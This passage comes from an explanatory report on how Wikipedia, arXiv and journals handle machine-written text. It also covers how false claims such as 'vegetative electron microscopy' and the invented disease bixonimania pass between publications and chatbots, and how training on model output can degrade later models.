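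The most important change may be to the burden of proof. Normally, an editor who removes material with a citation added in good faith has to name a specific problem with it. According to the information page, editors do not have to do this when a model certainly or almost certainly wrote the text. They can assume that the text is flawed, and whoever added it or wants to restore it has to show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies. For an article with 40 citations, this shifts hours of checking from the reviewing editor to the contributor.

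But the shift applies only when editors are nearly sure where the text came from, and according to the information page, very often they are not. Because some people write like chatbots, the guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes a sanction. It advises editors to look at whether the text follows the content policies and at the person's other recent edits. In doubtful cases, editors still have to open the sources. The ban saves them the most work when a contributor admits to using a model or leaves clear traces of it.

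### Whether the ban has reduced machine-written text

Wiki Education's figures for student editors are the best available data over time on whether people respond to rules. In mid-2025 the organisation began telling participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. From the start of the autumn 2025 term, it ran their edits through the detector Pangram and emailed anyone whose text Pangram flagged. It also produced training modules and videos, held office hours, and discouraged even the AI copyediting and translation that English Wikipedia permits.

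The flagged share then fell from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10%. In a survey at the end of the term, 87% of the instructors who had received alerts called them somewhat or very useful in their classes.

This fall began about half a year before the ban, so it is not evidence that the ban worked. The students also received warnings, training and personal emails from staff, unlike most new Wikipedia editors. If the students did use chatbots less, Wiki Education's efforts are the more likely cause, and the organisation credits its guidance and interventions.

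It isn't certain that the students used chatbots less. Some may have learned to disguise the text or switched to models whose text Pangram was missing that spring. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI-generated text Pangram classifies as human. There was also no comparable group of students who received no warnings. It is still fairly plausible that the emails helped, since the decline started in the same term as they did.

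The site-wide fall in flagged articles in early 2026 is also ambiguous, because detectors may have become less effective. A better test would compare how often claims fail verification in new articles, flagged or not, from before and after March 2026.

Wiki Education is now concentrating on verification. In a new exercise, students check whether the source cited for text that Pangram flagged in a past participant's work contains the claim. Wiki Education is also redesigning its peer review exercise so that students check each other's sources. These lessons would also be useful to students who don't use chatbots, because people misread sources too.

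### Wrongful accusations

An accusation of using a chatbot is harder to rebut than one of copying an unsupported claim, which a contributor can answer by quoting the source, because not using a chatbot leaves no direct evidence. Old drafts and notes may help, but not everyone keeps them, and a suspicious editor can say that a model produced those too.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a site about forum software, an editor with 16 years' experience on Wikipedia says they were accused of adding AI-generated text to an article that was mostly their own work. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, without success so far. The same post describes a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a place culturally important to the Modoc people of California. The article's author had to deny four times that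 they had used AI. Somebody had also hidden text in zero-size type in the discussion to detect whether the author was pasting it into a chatbot, but this detected nothing.

The post gives only one side of a continuing dispute and doesn't establish that either accusation was false, but it shows how long such an argument can last when neither side can end it. The editor also mentions reports that several people have left German Wikipedia after what they considered unfair accusations. Nobody seems to have counted these cases. They matter because a volunteer project that drives away a careful editor loses the articles that person would have written and checked.

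Better detectors would reduce wrongful accusations, and the best commercial ones rarely flag human writing. But many accusations are based on a reader's impression of the style, which is much less reliable.

David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, told Adair that the March guideline was not strict enough. Removing the exception for copyediting would simplify the rule, but it would most affect people who ask a model to correct their grammar, and their text is the hardest to tell from ordinary human writing.

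### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's policy on generative AI takes the opposite approach to Wikipedia's. Authors may use language models but must report significant use, as they would with other sophisticated software. They may not list a model as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, including any invented references or plagiarised passages that came from a model.

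On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who ignore this responsibility. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note to the author to replace made-up figures with real ones. Dietterich argued that such evidence makes the rest of the paper untrustworthy.

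arXiv's penalty is a one-year ban, after which it accepts the author's papers only if they have passed peer review. A moderator documents the evidence, the chair of the relevant section has to confirm it, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a more flexible version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, though arXiv will sometimes require peer-reviewed work first. It typically lifts the restriction after three peer-reviewed papers.

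arXiv needs no verdict on who wrote the prose to apply this rule, which is its great advantage over a ban on machine-written text. An accused author can refute the charge by producing the cited work. This protects people whose references look invented only because a catalogue lacks them. An invented reference doesn't prove that a model was involved, but it does show that the author failed to check it.

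All listed authors are liable, as Economist Writing Every Day notes. That gives co-authors a reason to read the whole paper, though it could be harsh on a student whose supervisor added the references. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only if everyone agreed to be listed. Adding someone's name without permission is serious misconduct, and arXiv would generally refer it to the person's institution.

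Physics collaborations can have thousands of authors, so applying the rule strictly could suspend all the experimentalists in a field for one person's mistake. arXiv would instead let the collaboration find and discipline the member who submitted the paper without clearance, and might also suspend that person. Sigurðsson says that this has happened several times, and that outsiders have also added a collaboration's name to papers without telling the collaboration.

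The rule is hard to enforce. arXiv uses an algorithm to identify suspicious papers, and readers can report others after publication. But by an earlier estimate, nearly four in five invented references in arXiv submissions get past moderation. Papers posted in August 2025 contained about 3,350 invented references. If affected papers typically had two each, applying the rule strictly would have meant proceedings against authors over nearly 1,700 papers from that month, and a section chair would have had to confirm each case.

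Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports similar doubts about whether arXiv's staff could police so many submissions. A rule can deter people without catching most violators, so "unenforceable" goes too far. A one-year ban is a severe penalty for skipping a check that takes minutes, and even a small chance of it may persuade authors to look up their references. It is unclear whether the ban has had this effect. A fall in invented references after May 2026 would be some evidence, although better models and automatic citation checkers could also cause one.

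arXiv also has to keep changing its tools. Sigurðsson says that the difficulty lies less in finding possible countermeasures than in testing them and building them into a working system, because they soon go out of date. Authors adapt as well. A free reference checker can help a careful author remove false citations, and it can help a careless one remove the evidence.

### Limits on who and how many

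In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which leaves its moderators fewer papers to check. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never listed such papers among the types it accepts, and moderators had let them in at their discretion, so this was not formally a new rule. arXiv may do the same in other fields if they receive a similar influx of AI-generated submissions.

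That saves moderators time by passing the work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers also miss most invented references. It delays good review articles along with bad ones, and in a fast-moving field a review article that spends a year with a journal may be out of date when it appears. It does not affect original research, which is harder to replace.

Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, says that fraudulent submissions are increasing, that a large fraction of them are AI-generated, and that the rule is mainly meant to discourage unskilled beginners from "sending some rubbish to arXiv" (Jones, 2026). The rule also makes posting harder for honest newcomers, especially those who know nobody who can endorse them. People who have already posted in the same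 section need no endorsement, so the rule does not restrict established authors who start submitting more.

The October 2026 cap applies to them too. Each person may now submit two papers a month and have no more than three active submissions at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteers restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools.

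arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last group generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the total roughly doubled. According to 闻乐 (2026), arXiv is also seeing more "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several and submit each separately.

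The cap discourages authors from splitting one study into several papers, because three such papers would exceed the monthly limit. Rejected papers count too, so an author who submits a hopeless paper has one fewer submission left that month for a better one. These incentives could improve quality even if the total number of papers keeps growing.

Submissions kept growing at first after the author cap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Average growth over the previous two years had been about 2.8% a month. One month is too short to judge the cap, since October is a day longer than September and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. But a large immediate reduction is very unlikely given this figure.

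A cap affects the total only if many papers come from people who exceed it. If 1,000 people had each been submitting five papers a month, a limit of two would remove 3,000 submissions, about 7% of September's total, and ordinary growth would replace those within three months. The reduction would be smaller if co-authors took turns submitting. telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone listed on it, and expects large collaborations to avoid it this way. A paper mill could also submit under its customers' names, though each customer would need an endorsement.

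Prachee Avasthi, who advocates open science, objects to the cap in principle, arguing that it ties the amount of science entering the record to how much time volunteer moderators have instead of to how much science people do (Avasthi, 2026). A researcher who uses AI agents and laboratory automation may get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi regards the results as human science because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Avasthi disclosed that Claude had organised the post from a set of complaints and ideas, and that the draft was then revised wherever Avasthi disagreed with it. This kind of use would be acceptable under arXiv's authorship policy but not under Wikipedia's ban.

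The objection is strongest for a small group that produces several sound papers at once and has to wait to share them. But arXiv is still short of moderators. If it accepts papers faster than moderators can check them, it has to choose between longer delays and less screening, and both affect good papers too. A fairer rule might give a larger allowance to people whose earlier papers held up, although that would again favour established researchers.

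SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, paused new submissions about AI for 90 days after receiving a record number of submissions and a large volume of AI-generated papers. It exempted empirical social research on AI in society and papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted. It also required authors to link an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, to their accounts. Moderators can easily recognise a paper's topic, but the pause excluded human-written papers about AI models and let through AI-generated papers on other topics.

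### Journals and disclosure

In early 2023 a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author. Journal editors quickly agreed to forbid this. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, reasoned that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or enter into a copyright agreement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same view. It also asks authors to disclose AI assistance when they submit a paper, and to review the output carefully because it can sound authoritative but be wrong or biased.

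In January 2023, the Science journals banned text from ChatGPT and similar tools and said that using it would count as scientific misconduct. That November, they began allowing it with disclosure. Other large publishers had permitted it from the start. Their rules differ on polishing text, which is by far the most common use of these tools. Springer Nature, for example, does not require authors to declare AI-assisted copyediting.

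These policies seem to have had little effect on what authors do. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2026, PNAS) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted an AI policy, and most of these required disclosure. Signs of AI-assisted writing increased sharply in journals with and without policies, and the two groups did not differ significantly. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed using AI.

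Most of the policies permit AI use, so its continued rise does not by itself mean they have failed. There is also little reason to expect AI use to differ between journals because of their policies. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will take it, and may send a rejected manuscript to several others, so one journal's policy has little influence on the drafting. Authors choose their tools based on the habits of their field and the language they have to write in.

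The near-absence of disclosure is a more serious failure. Some authors have a legitimate reason to say nothing, because not every policy requires them to declare that a model polished their text. But that can hardly explain a disclosure rate of one in a thousand when surveys find that many researchers use the models and some write first drafts with them. Authors who disclose may worry that reviewers will think less of the paper, while those who say nothing run almost no risk, because an editor usually can't prove that a model helped. A disclosure rule in this form burdens the most honest authors, and readers learn little from it about the rest.

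Journals could require authors to confirm that every cited work exists and supports the claim, and to supply the relevant passage for the most important ones. Editors could check a few citations at random. This would take authors some time, but they should have read those passages already. The rule would apply equally to people who wrote their papers without help.

The Lancet audit found that penalties after publication are also weak. Until publishers act more often, an author whose paper contains an invented reference risks less at most journals than on arXiv, even though arXiv does no peer review.

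### When an AI finds a correct result

If an AI system proves a theorem and a proof-checking program confirms every step, arXiv's policy allows a person to submit the paper as long as they report how the system was used and accept responsibility for the contents. If the system proves six theorems in a month and the person writes a paper on each, arXiv's submission cap allows them to submit only two of the papers that month, regardless of their quality. The other four have to wait or find another submitter.

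A journal also requires a human author, which may be harder to arrange. Under the ICMJE's criteria, authors must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Someone who only typed the problem into an AI model would have trouble meeting these criteria. They exist to stop people from claiming credit for work they did not do, but if applied strictly, they could leave a correct proof with nobody who qualifies as its author. A mathematician who studies the proof, explains it and connects it to earlier work has a much better claim to authorship, and the explanation helps readers.

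English Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated text covers the wording of articles, not their subject matter, so an editor can describe the theorem in their own words once a reliable source has published it. The information page advises against citing works that a model created unless a reliable publisher has checked them for accuracy. If editors remove a machine-written account of the proof, someone can write a replacement from the same sources.

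If a program has formally verified a proof, a person can reasonably take responsibility for it without following every step, provided that the formal statement expresses the theorem in the paper. Somebody still has to check that it does, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. There is usually no such program for an experiment or a historical argument, so an author who signs without understanding the work is relying only on the model.

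## How false statements pass between papers, Wikipedia, search tools and chatbots

Errors passed between Wikipedia and other publications long before chatbots existed. In 2008 a student in New York jokingly wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name. Wikipedia's article later cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it.

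Circular citation occurs when a text cites a source that got the statement from that same text. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia. But journalists seldom mention where they looked up a minor fact, so editors often can't tell which publications relied on Wikipedia.

Circular citation misleads readers because they take agreement between sources as evidence. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds of being true, and any one source is four times as likely to contain the claim if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources would raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of 98%. If two of the sources copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

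### Retrieval and training

Chatbots can take part in the same process. A search engine or a web crawler (a program that copies pages in bulk) collects a false statement from a published paper or article, and a chatbot repeats it in an answer. If the user puts that answer into a new paper or article, search engines and crawlers collect that text too, and the next person who searches finds two texts that make the same false statement.

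A false statement can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot's software searches the web when a user asks a question and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The statement can therefore appear in answers as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, often within days. A correction can reach answers just as quickly once somebody fixes the page and the search engine indexes it again, but copies on other sites stay wrong.

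A false statement can take months to reach a chatbot through training, because the developer has to collect a large body of text, train a model on it and then release the model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the statement after certain texts, especially if the statement occurs many times in the data. Correcting the original page afterwards doesn't change the finished model. The developer can't simply delete the statement from the model either, because what the model has learned is stored across billions of numbers. The developer can filter the data for the next model or train the current one further. If the chatbot searches the web, it may also find a page that contradicts what the model learned.

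Errors from retrieval are also easier to trace than errors from training, because the chatbot can link to the page it used.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known case of an error that models learned in training is "vegetative electron microscopy", a method that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised these two-column papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard method. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

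Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released in 2024, still produced it. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages.

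This is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. The phrase is most likely to appear when the prompt is a passage from the original papers, so a chemist who asks a chatbot to describe an ordinary microscope might never see it.

It is much less certain that models put the phrase into later papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model may have picked up the phrase and produced text that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* presents this as speculation. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, so the Farsi error could explain the later papers as well as the early ones. The fraudsters could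 also have copied from each other. The paper that first drew attention to the phrase matched a 2022 advertisement, in Farsi, selling places on its author list. A chemist flagged the paper in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have been responsible for it, though GPT-3 was already available.

Publishers were slow to correct the phrase after investigators pointed it out. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the wording in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper, telling Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose from bacteria, which is not a vegetative structure. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

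Developers could remove every text containing the phrase from their training data. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles like theirs, which explain the mistake. A model trained on those articles might learn that the phrase is nonsense.

### A disease that researchers made up

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues tested the first steps of the loop by inventing bixonimania, a disease that supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink eyelids from looking at screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

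In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of the answers came from questions that named the disease, which easily drew false answers because at first the only pages about it were fake. Questions about symptoms were a harder test. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and got to bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

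Osmanovic Thunström planted the word where Common Crawl would find it, intending it to enter training data. But the dates suggest that the April answers came from retrieval. The first blog post appeared in mid-March, and a developer could hardly have collected it, trained a model and released it within a few weeks. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), went online on 6 May, too late to have influenced those answers. The answers probably came from the blog posts, so screening by a preprint server would not have prevented them.

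A paper by other researchers in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says that this citation made the models treat the disease as more credible. If so, it would be a rare example of a falsehood gaining support from a paper that had repeated it. However, she does not compare the models' answers from before and after the citation. It is also unclear whether the researchers who cited the preprint had heard of the disease from a chatbot, since an ordinary search could have led them to it.

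Cureus retracted the paper at the end of March 2026. On 10 April, days after Nature reported on the experiment, the preprint server withdrew the May preprint, which had been online for 23 months. Several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. Retrieval allows quick correction, but in this case only a report in a leading journal prompted it.

The experiment used a new word that appeared on no honest page. A false claim about a well-studied disease would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The result therefore applies mainly to obscure subjects, where users are also least able to spot a mistake.

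### Invented works in Google Scholar

An invented reference can spread even if no chatbot repeats it. When Google Scholar finds a work in a paper's reference list but can't find the work itself, it may create an entry from the citation alone. Many of these entries are for real books and old articles that are not online. But an invented work can also get an entry, which makes the work look real to anyone who searches for its title.

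Zhao and colleagues counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, so their estimate of the number of invented references leaves out any invented work that enough authors have copied. Any automatic reference checker with a similar rule will also miss the invented references that have been copied most.

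It isn't clear how several papers come to cite the same invented work. An author may copy the reference from an earlier paper, or a model may produce the same title again. Copying is more likely, because the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced invented references already in print, though the test was small.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train on the open papers that contain them. They did not measure whether this happens. If it were already common, the 26 models should have reproduced more of the invented references in published papers, unless those papers were too recent to be in their training data.

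### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that the language model Grok writes and edits. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles. Much of its text comes from Wikipedia, so a reader who finds the same statement in both may count one source twice.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost every article in the new encyclopedia with the Wikipedia article of the same title. They cut the articles into passages of 250 tokens and used a small language model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how closely the vectors u and v of two passages point in the same direction:

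similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These had an average similarity score of 0.90, where identical passages score 1, and the others averaged 0.77. Two passages about the same subject can score highly without sharing a sentence, so the scores don't measure how much text was copied.

Some Grokipedia articles without the notice were also copied from Wikipedia. One on an Indian power station reproduced a sentence beginning "Commissioned on 1996", including the grammatical error. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations led to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so readers can rarely tell from the reference lists where the text came from.

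Grokipedia often cites worse sources where it departs from Wikipedia. Among Grokipedia articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the corresponding Wikipedia articles. Using Wikipedia's blacklist to judge a rival is a little unfair, and Triedman does contract work for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation. But Grokipedia also did worse on ratings from outside Wikipedia, with sites rated fairly reliable or better making up 21.3% of its citations, compared with 27.4% of Wikipedia's.

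*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examined which Wikipedia articles xAI had included in Grokipedia and which Grok had rewritten. With other factors held constant, the chance of inclusion rose from 0.5% for an article with few readers to 83% for one with very many. Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references or recent disputes among editors. In articles on politics and conspiracy theories, the account of who did what to whom stayed largely the same, but on some topics Grok used more language of praise or conflict. The study counted every article without the Wikipedia notice as rewritten, so it would have misclassified the one on the power station, and its figures overstate the amount of rewriting.

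A copy can also preserve an error that Wikipedia's editors have since fixed. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any Grokipedia article had changed after 24 April 2026. They compared archived versions of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found identical text in every case. In their larger sample, 13,002 suggested edits were awaiting a decision. Before the halt, a typical suggestion was decided on in about three minutes.

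Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Adair, a journalism professor, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or one every 175 words, although the article was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Grok seemed to have made up only seven of these details entirely. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's 700-word article about Adair had no errors. Adair checked only two Grokipedia articles, but few people could check them as thoroughly as he could. He also found that Grokipedia added information and context that Wikipedia often lacks.

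Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but far less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson refer to a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers. Most of the Grokipedia citations were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The count doesn't measure how many of the cited statements were false.

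In a smaller test by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, Dataconomy reports. The citations were on more obscure topics, and one supported claims about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where Grokipedia's errors had received wide coverage, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The sample is tiny and OpenAI has since released newer models, but the test, like the bixonimania experiment, suggests that chatbots are most vulnerable to false claims when few other pages cover a subject.

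### Which links are documented

The strength of the evidence varies along the loop:

| Case | An AI system repeated or copied the text | The text returned in a new publication | An AI system then took this as confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Documented in tests | Papers documented, a model's role inferred | Not tested |
| Bixonimania | Documented | One paper documented, a chatbot's role unknown | The experimenter's impression |
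| Invented references | Models usually produce new ones | Documented in Google Scholar, copying inferred | Argued, not measured |
| Text that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia | Documented | Not traced | Not traced |

None of these cases shows the same false statement passing from a published source to a search tool or chatbot and back into a published source. Each step is plausible, and there is other evidence that machine-written text gets back into published sources. Wikipedia already cites many French-language news sites that appear to be largely AI-generated. The full loop has probably happened somewhere, but it would be hard to prove because people rarely record that they got a sentence from a chatbot.

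How much damage the loop does depends on how many new texts repeat each false one before somebody corrects it. If the average is k, one original leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

texts, as long as k is less than 1. With k at 0.5 the total is two, and at 0.9 it is ten. If k is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until something changes. Nobody has measured k for false statements in the shared record. "Vegetative electron microscopy" had reached only 22 papers eight years after its first known use in an Iranian paper, which is slow. But a specialist can see at once that the phrase is nonsense, and a plausible wrong number could travel much further before anyone noticed.

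Chatbots could raise or lower k. They raise it by letting people produce text quickly without opening a source. A chatbot that searches the web may lower it by finding a correction that a hurried author would have missed.

### How corrections break the loop

Reverting a Wikipedia edit corrects one page, and chatbots that look up that page can use the corrected text soon afterwards. It does not correct Grokipedia, other sites that copied the article, or models already trained on it. Reverting therefore works best before anyone has copied the error.

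Retracting a paper is slower and doesn't change the papers that cite it. Journals usually leave a retracted paper online with a notice, but a crawler may have copied it before the notice was added. Putting the warning where software will find it helps. The title of the withdrawn bixonimania preprint now begins with "Withdrawn", and the page gives fabricated content as the reason, so a chatbot that retrieves the page gets the warning along with the name of the disease. If the server had deleted the page, the explanation would be gone, but the paper that cited the preprint would still be online.

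Reading the source can stop a false statement at any point in the loop. Anyone who had opened the bixonimania preprints would have found the admission that they were made up. An author who sees the full text of every work before citing it will never cite one that does not exist, however many Google Scholar entries it has. Automatic checkers would be safer if they required a record from a publisher or a library and ignored entries based only on citations.

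To expose circular citation, an editor has to compare dates as well as read the cited source, because the source does contain the claim. An editor could use the search tool WikiBlame to see that someone added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia in 2008 without a source, before the newspaper article cited for it was published. For a statement that a chatbot learned in training, there is no page to open or date to compare, so the user has to find an independent source or leave the statement out.

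## Whether machine-written text in training data harms later models

A model can learn one false phrase from a badly digitised paper and repeat it years later. The broader worry is that machine-written text will make future models worse in general, even if most of its statements are true. This argument has four premises: that Wikipedia, preprint servers, journals and the rest of the web contain more and more machine-written text, that AI developers train heavily on these sources, that the developers' filters don't remove the machine-written text, and that training on it makes models worse.

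The first premise is true, and the second and third are largely true. The fourth holds in experiments where each model is trained mainly on its predecessor's output, but it is much weaker for developers who keep their older human-written text and add to it.

### Machine-written text on the web

Language models now help with most new papers in biomedicine and astronomy, and they write a noticeable share of new Wikipedia articles. But the largest source of training text is the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers about 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The share of pages with text that a model had generated or edited grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied widely by type of page:

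| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

The most central group has a few hundred domains, including Wikimedia's, so 11.6% is the group's average, not an estimate for Wikipedia. A developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less machine-written text than one who samples the web evenly.

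The marketing agency Graphite found that the share of new online articles generated primarily by AI had stopped growing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Graphite ran AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles published between January 2020 and March 2026. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

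These findings are compatible because Graphite measured new articles and the Common Crawl study measured everything online. Suppose a collection of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written. The machine-written share of the collection is 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three, although the share among new pages stays at 50%.

Growth slows each year in this example, but the Common Crawl study found that it had sped up. Graphite looked only at English articles and listicles, so the share of machine-written text may still be rising on the sites of shops and small businesses and on sites in other languages. Site owners may also be using models to rewrite old pages. A plateau in new articles therefore doesn't mean that the text available for training has stopped changing.

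### What developers train on and what their filters keep

Many developers start from Common Crawl and add sources they consider especially good. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but saw less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. On average, it therefore saw a sentence from Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as one from Common Crawl. Developers now publish much less about their training data, so nobody outside the companies knows how heavily they currently weight each source.

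In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl from before 2023, and each removed about half of the sample or more. Keeping only English text left 28%. A filter against repetition left 45%, and one that requires a few common English words left 50%. The combination used for a dataset called RefinedWeb left 13%, and the strictest pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, left 2%.

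These filters look for features such as the right language, little repetition and informative prose, which a chatbot's text usually has. None of them checks whether a page is true or who wrote it. A strict filter may favour machine-written pages over clumsy human ones. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that public filters judge a document's form and not its correctness, and traced some faulty machine-made text into Common Crawl and a published training dataset.

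Mohri and colleagues found that large models can tolerate bad data, which would make weak filtering matter less. They trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web crawl and on filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was low, but the best when there was enough. Large models also improved when the team added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France".

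This result supports keeping odd and untidy human pages, but it is weak evidence about machine-written text because the crawl was from before 2023. Mohri and colleagues mention that false content could do harm if it looks just like good content. They did not find much of it in the crawl, but unchecked chatbot text with false claims fits that description well.

### How repeated training loses variety

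Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A bell curve is enough to show how it happens. Take 100 measurements and fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable:

mean = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) / 100

variance = [(x₁ − mean)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − mean)²] / 100

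The next step is to discard the measurements, draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those values, and repeat. Each new curve is a very small model trained only on the previous curve's output.

The fitted mean lies in the middle of its own sample, so the values are slightly closer to it than to the mean of the curve that produced them. On average the fitted variance is therefore 99/100 of the previous one, and after n rounds

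expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/100)ⁿ

After 100 rounds, 37% of the variance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Rare values decline the most. If the mean had stayed in place, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from it would have fallen from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

Averaging over many runs makes collapse look milder than it usually is, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what will probably happen in a single run, because developers can afford only one.

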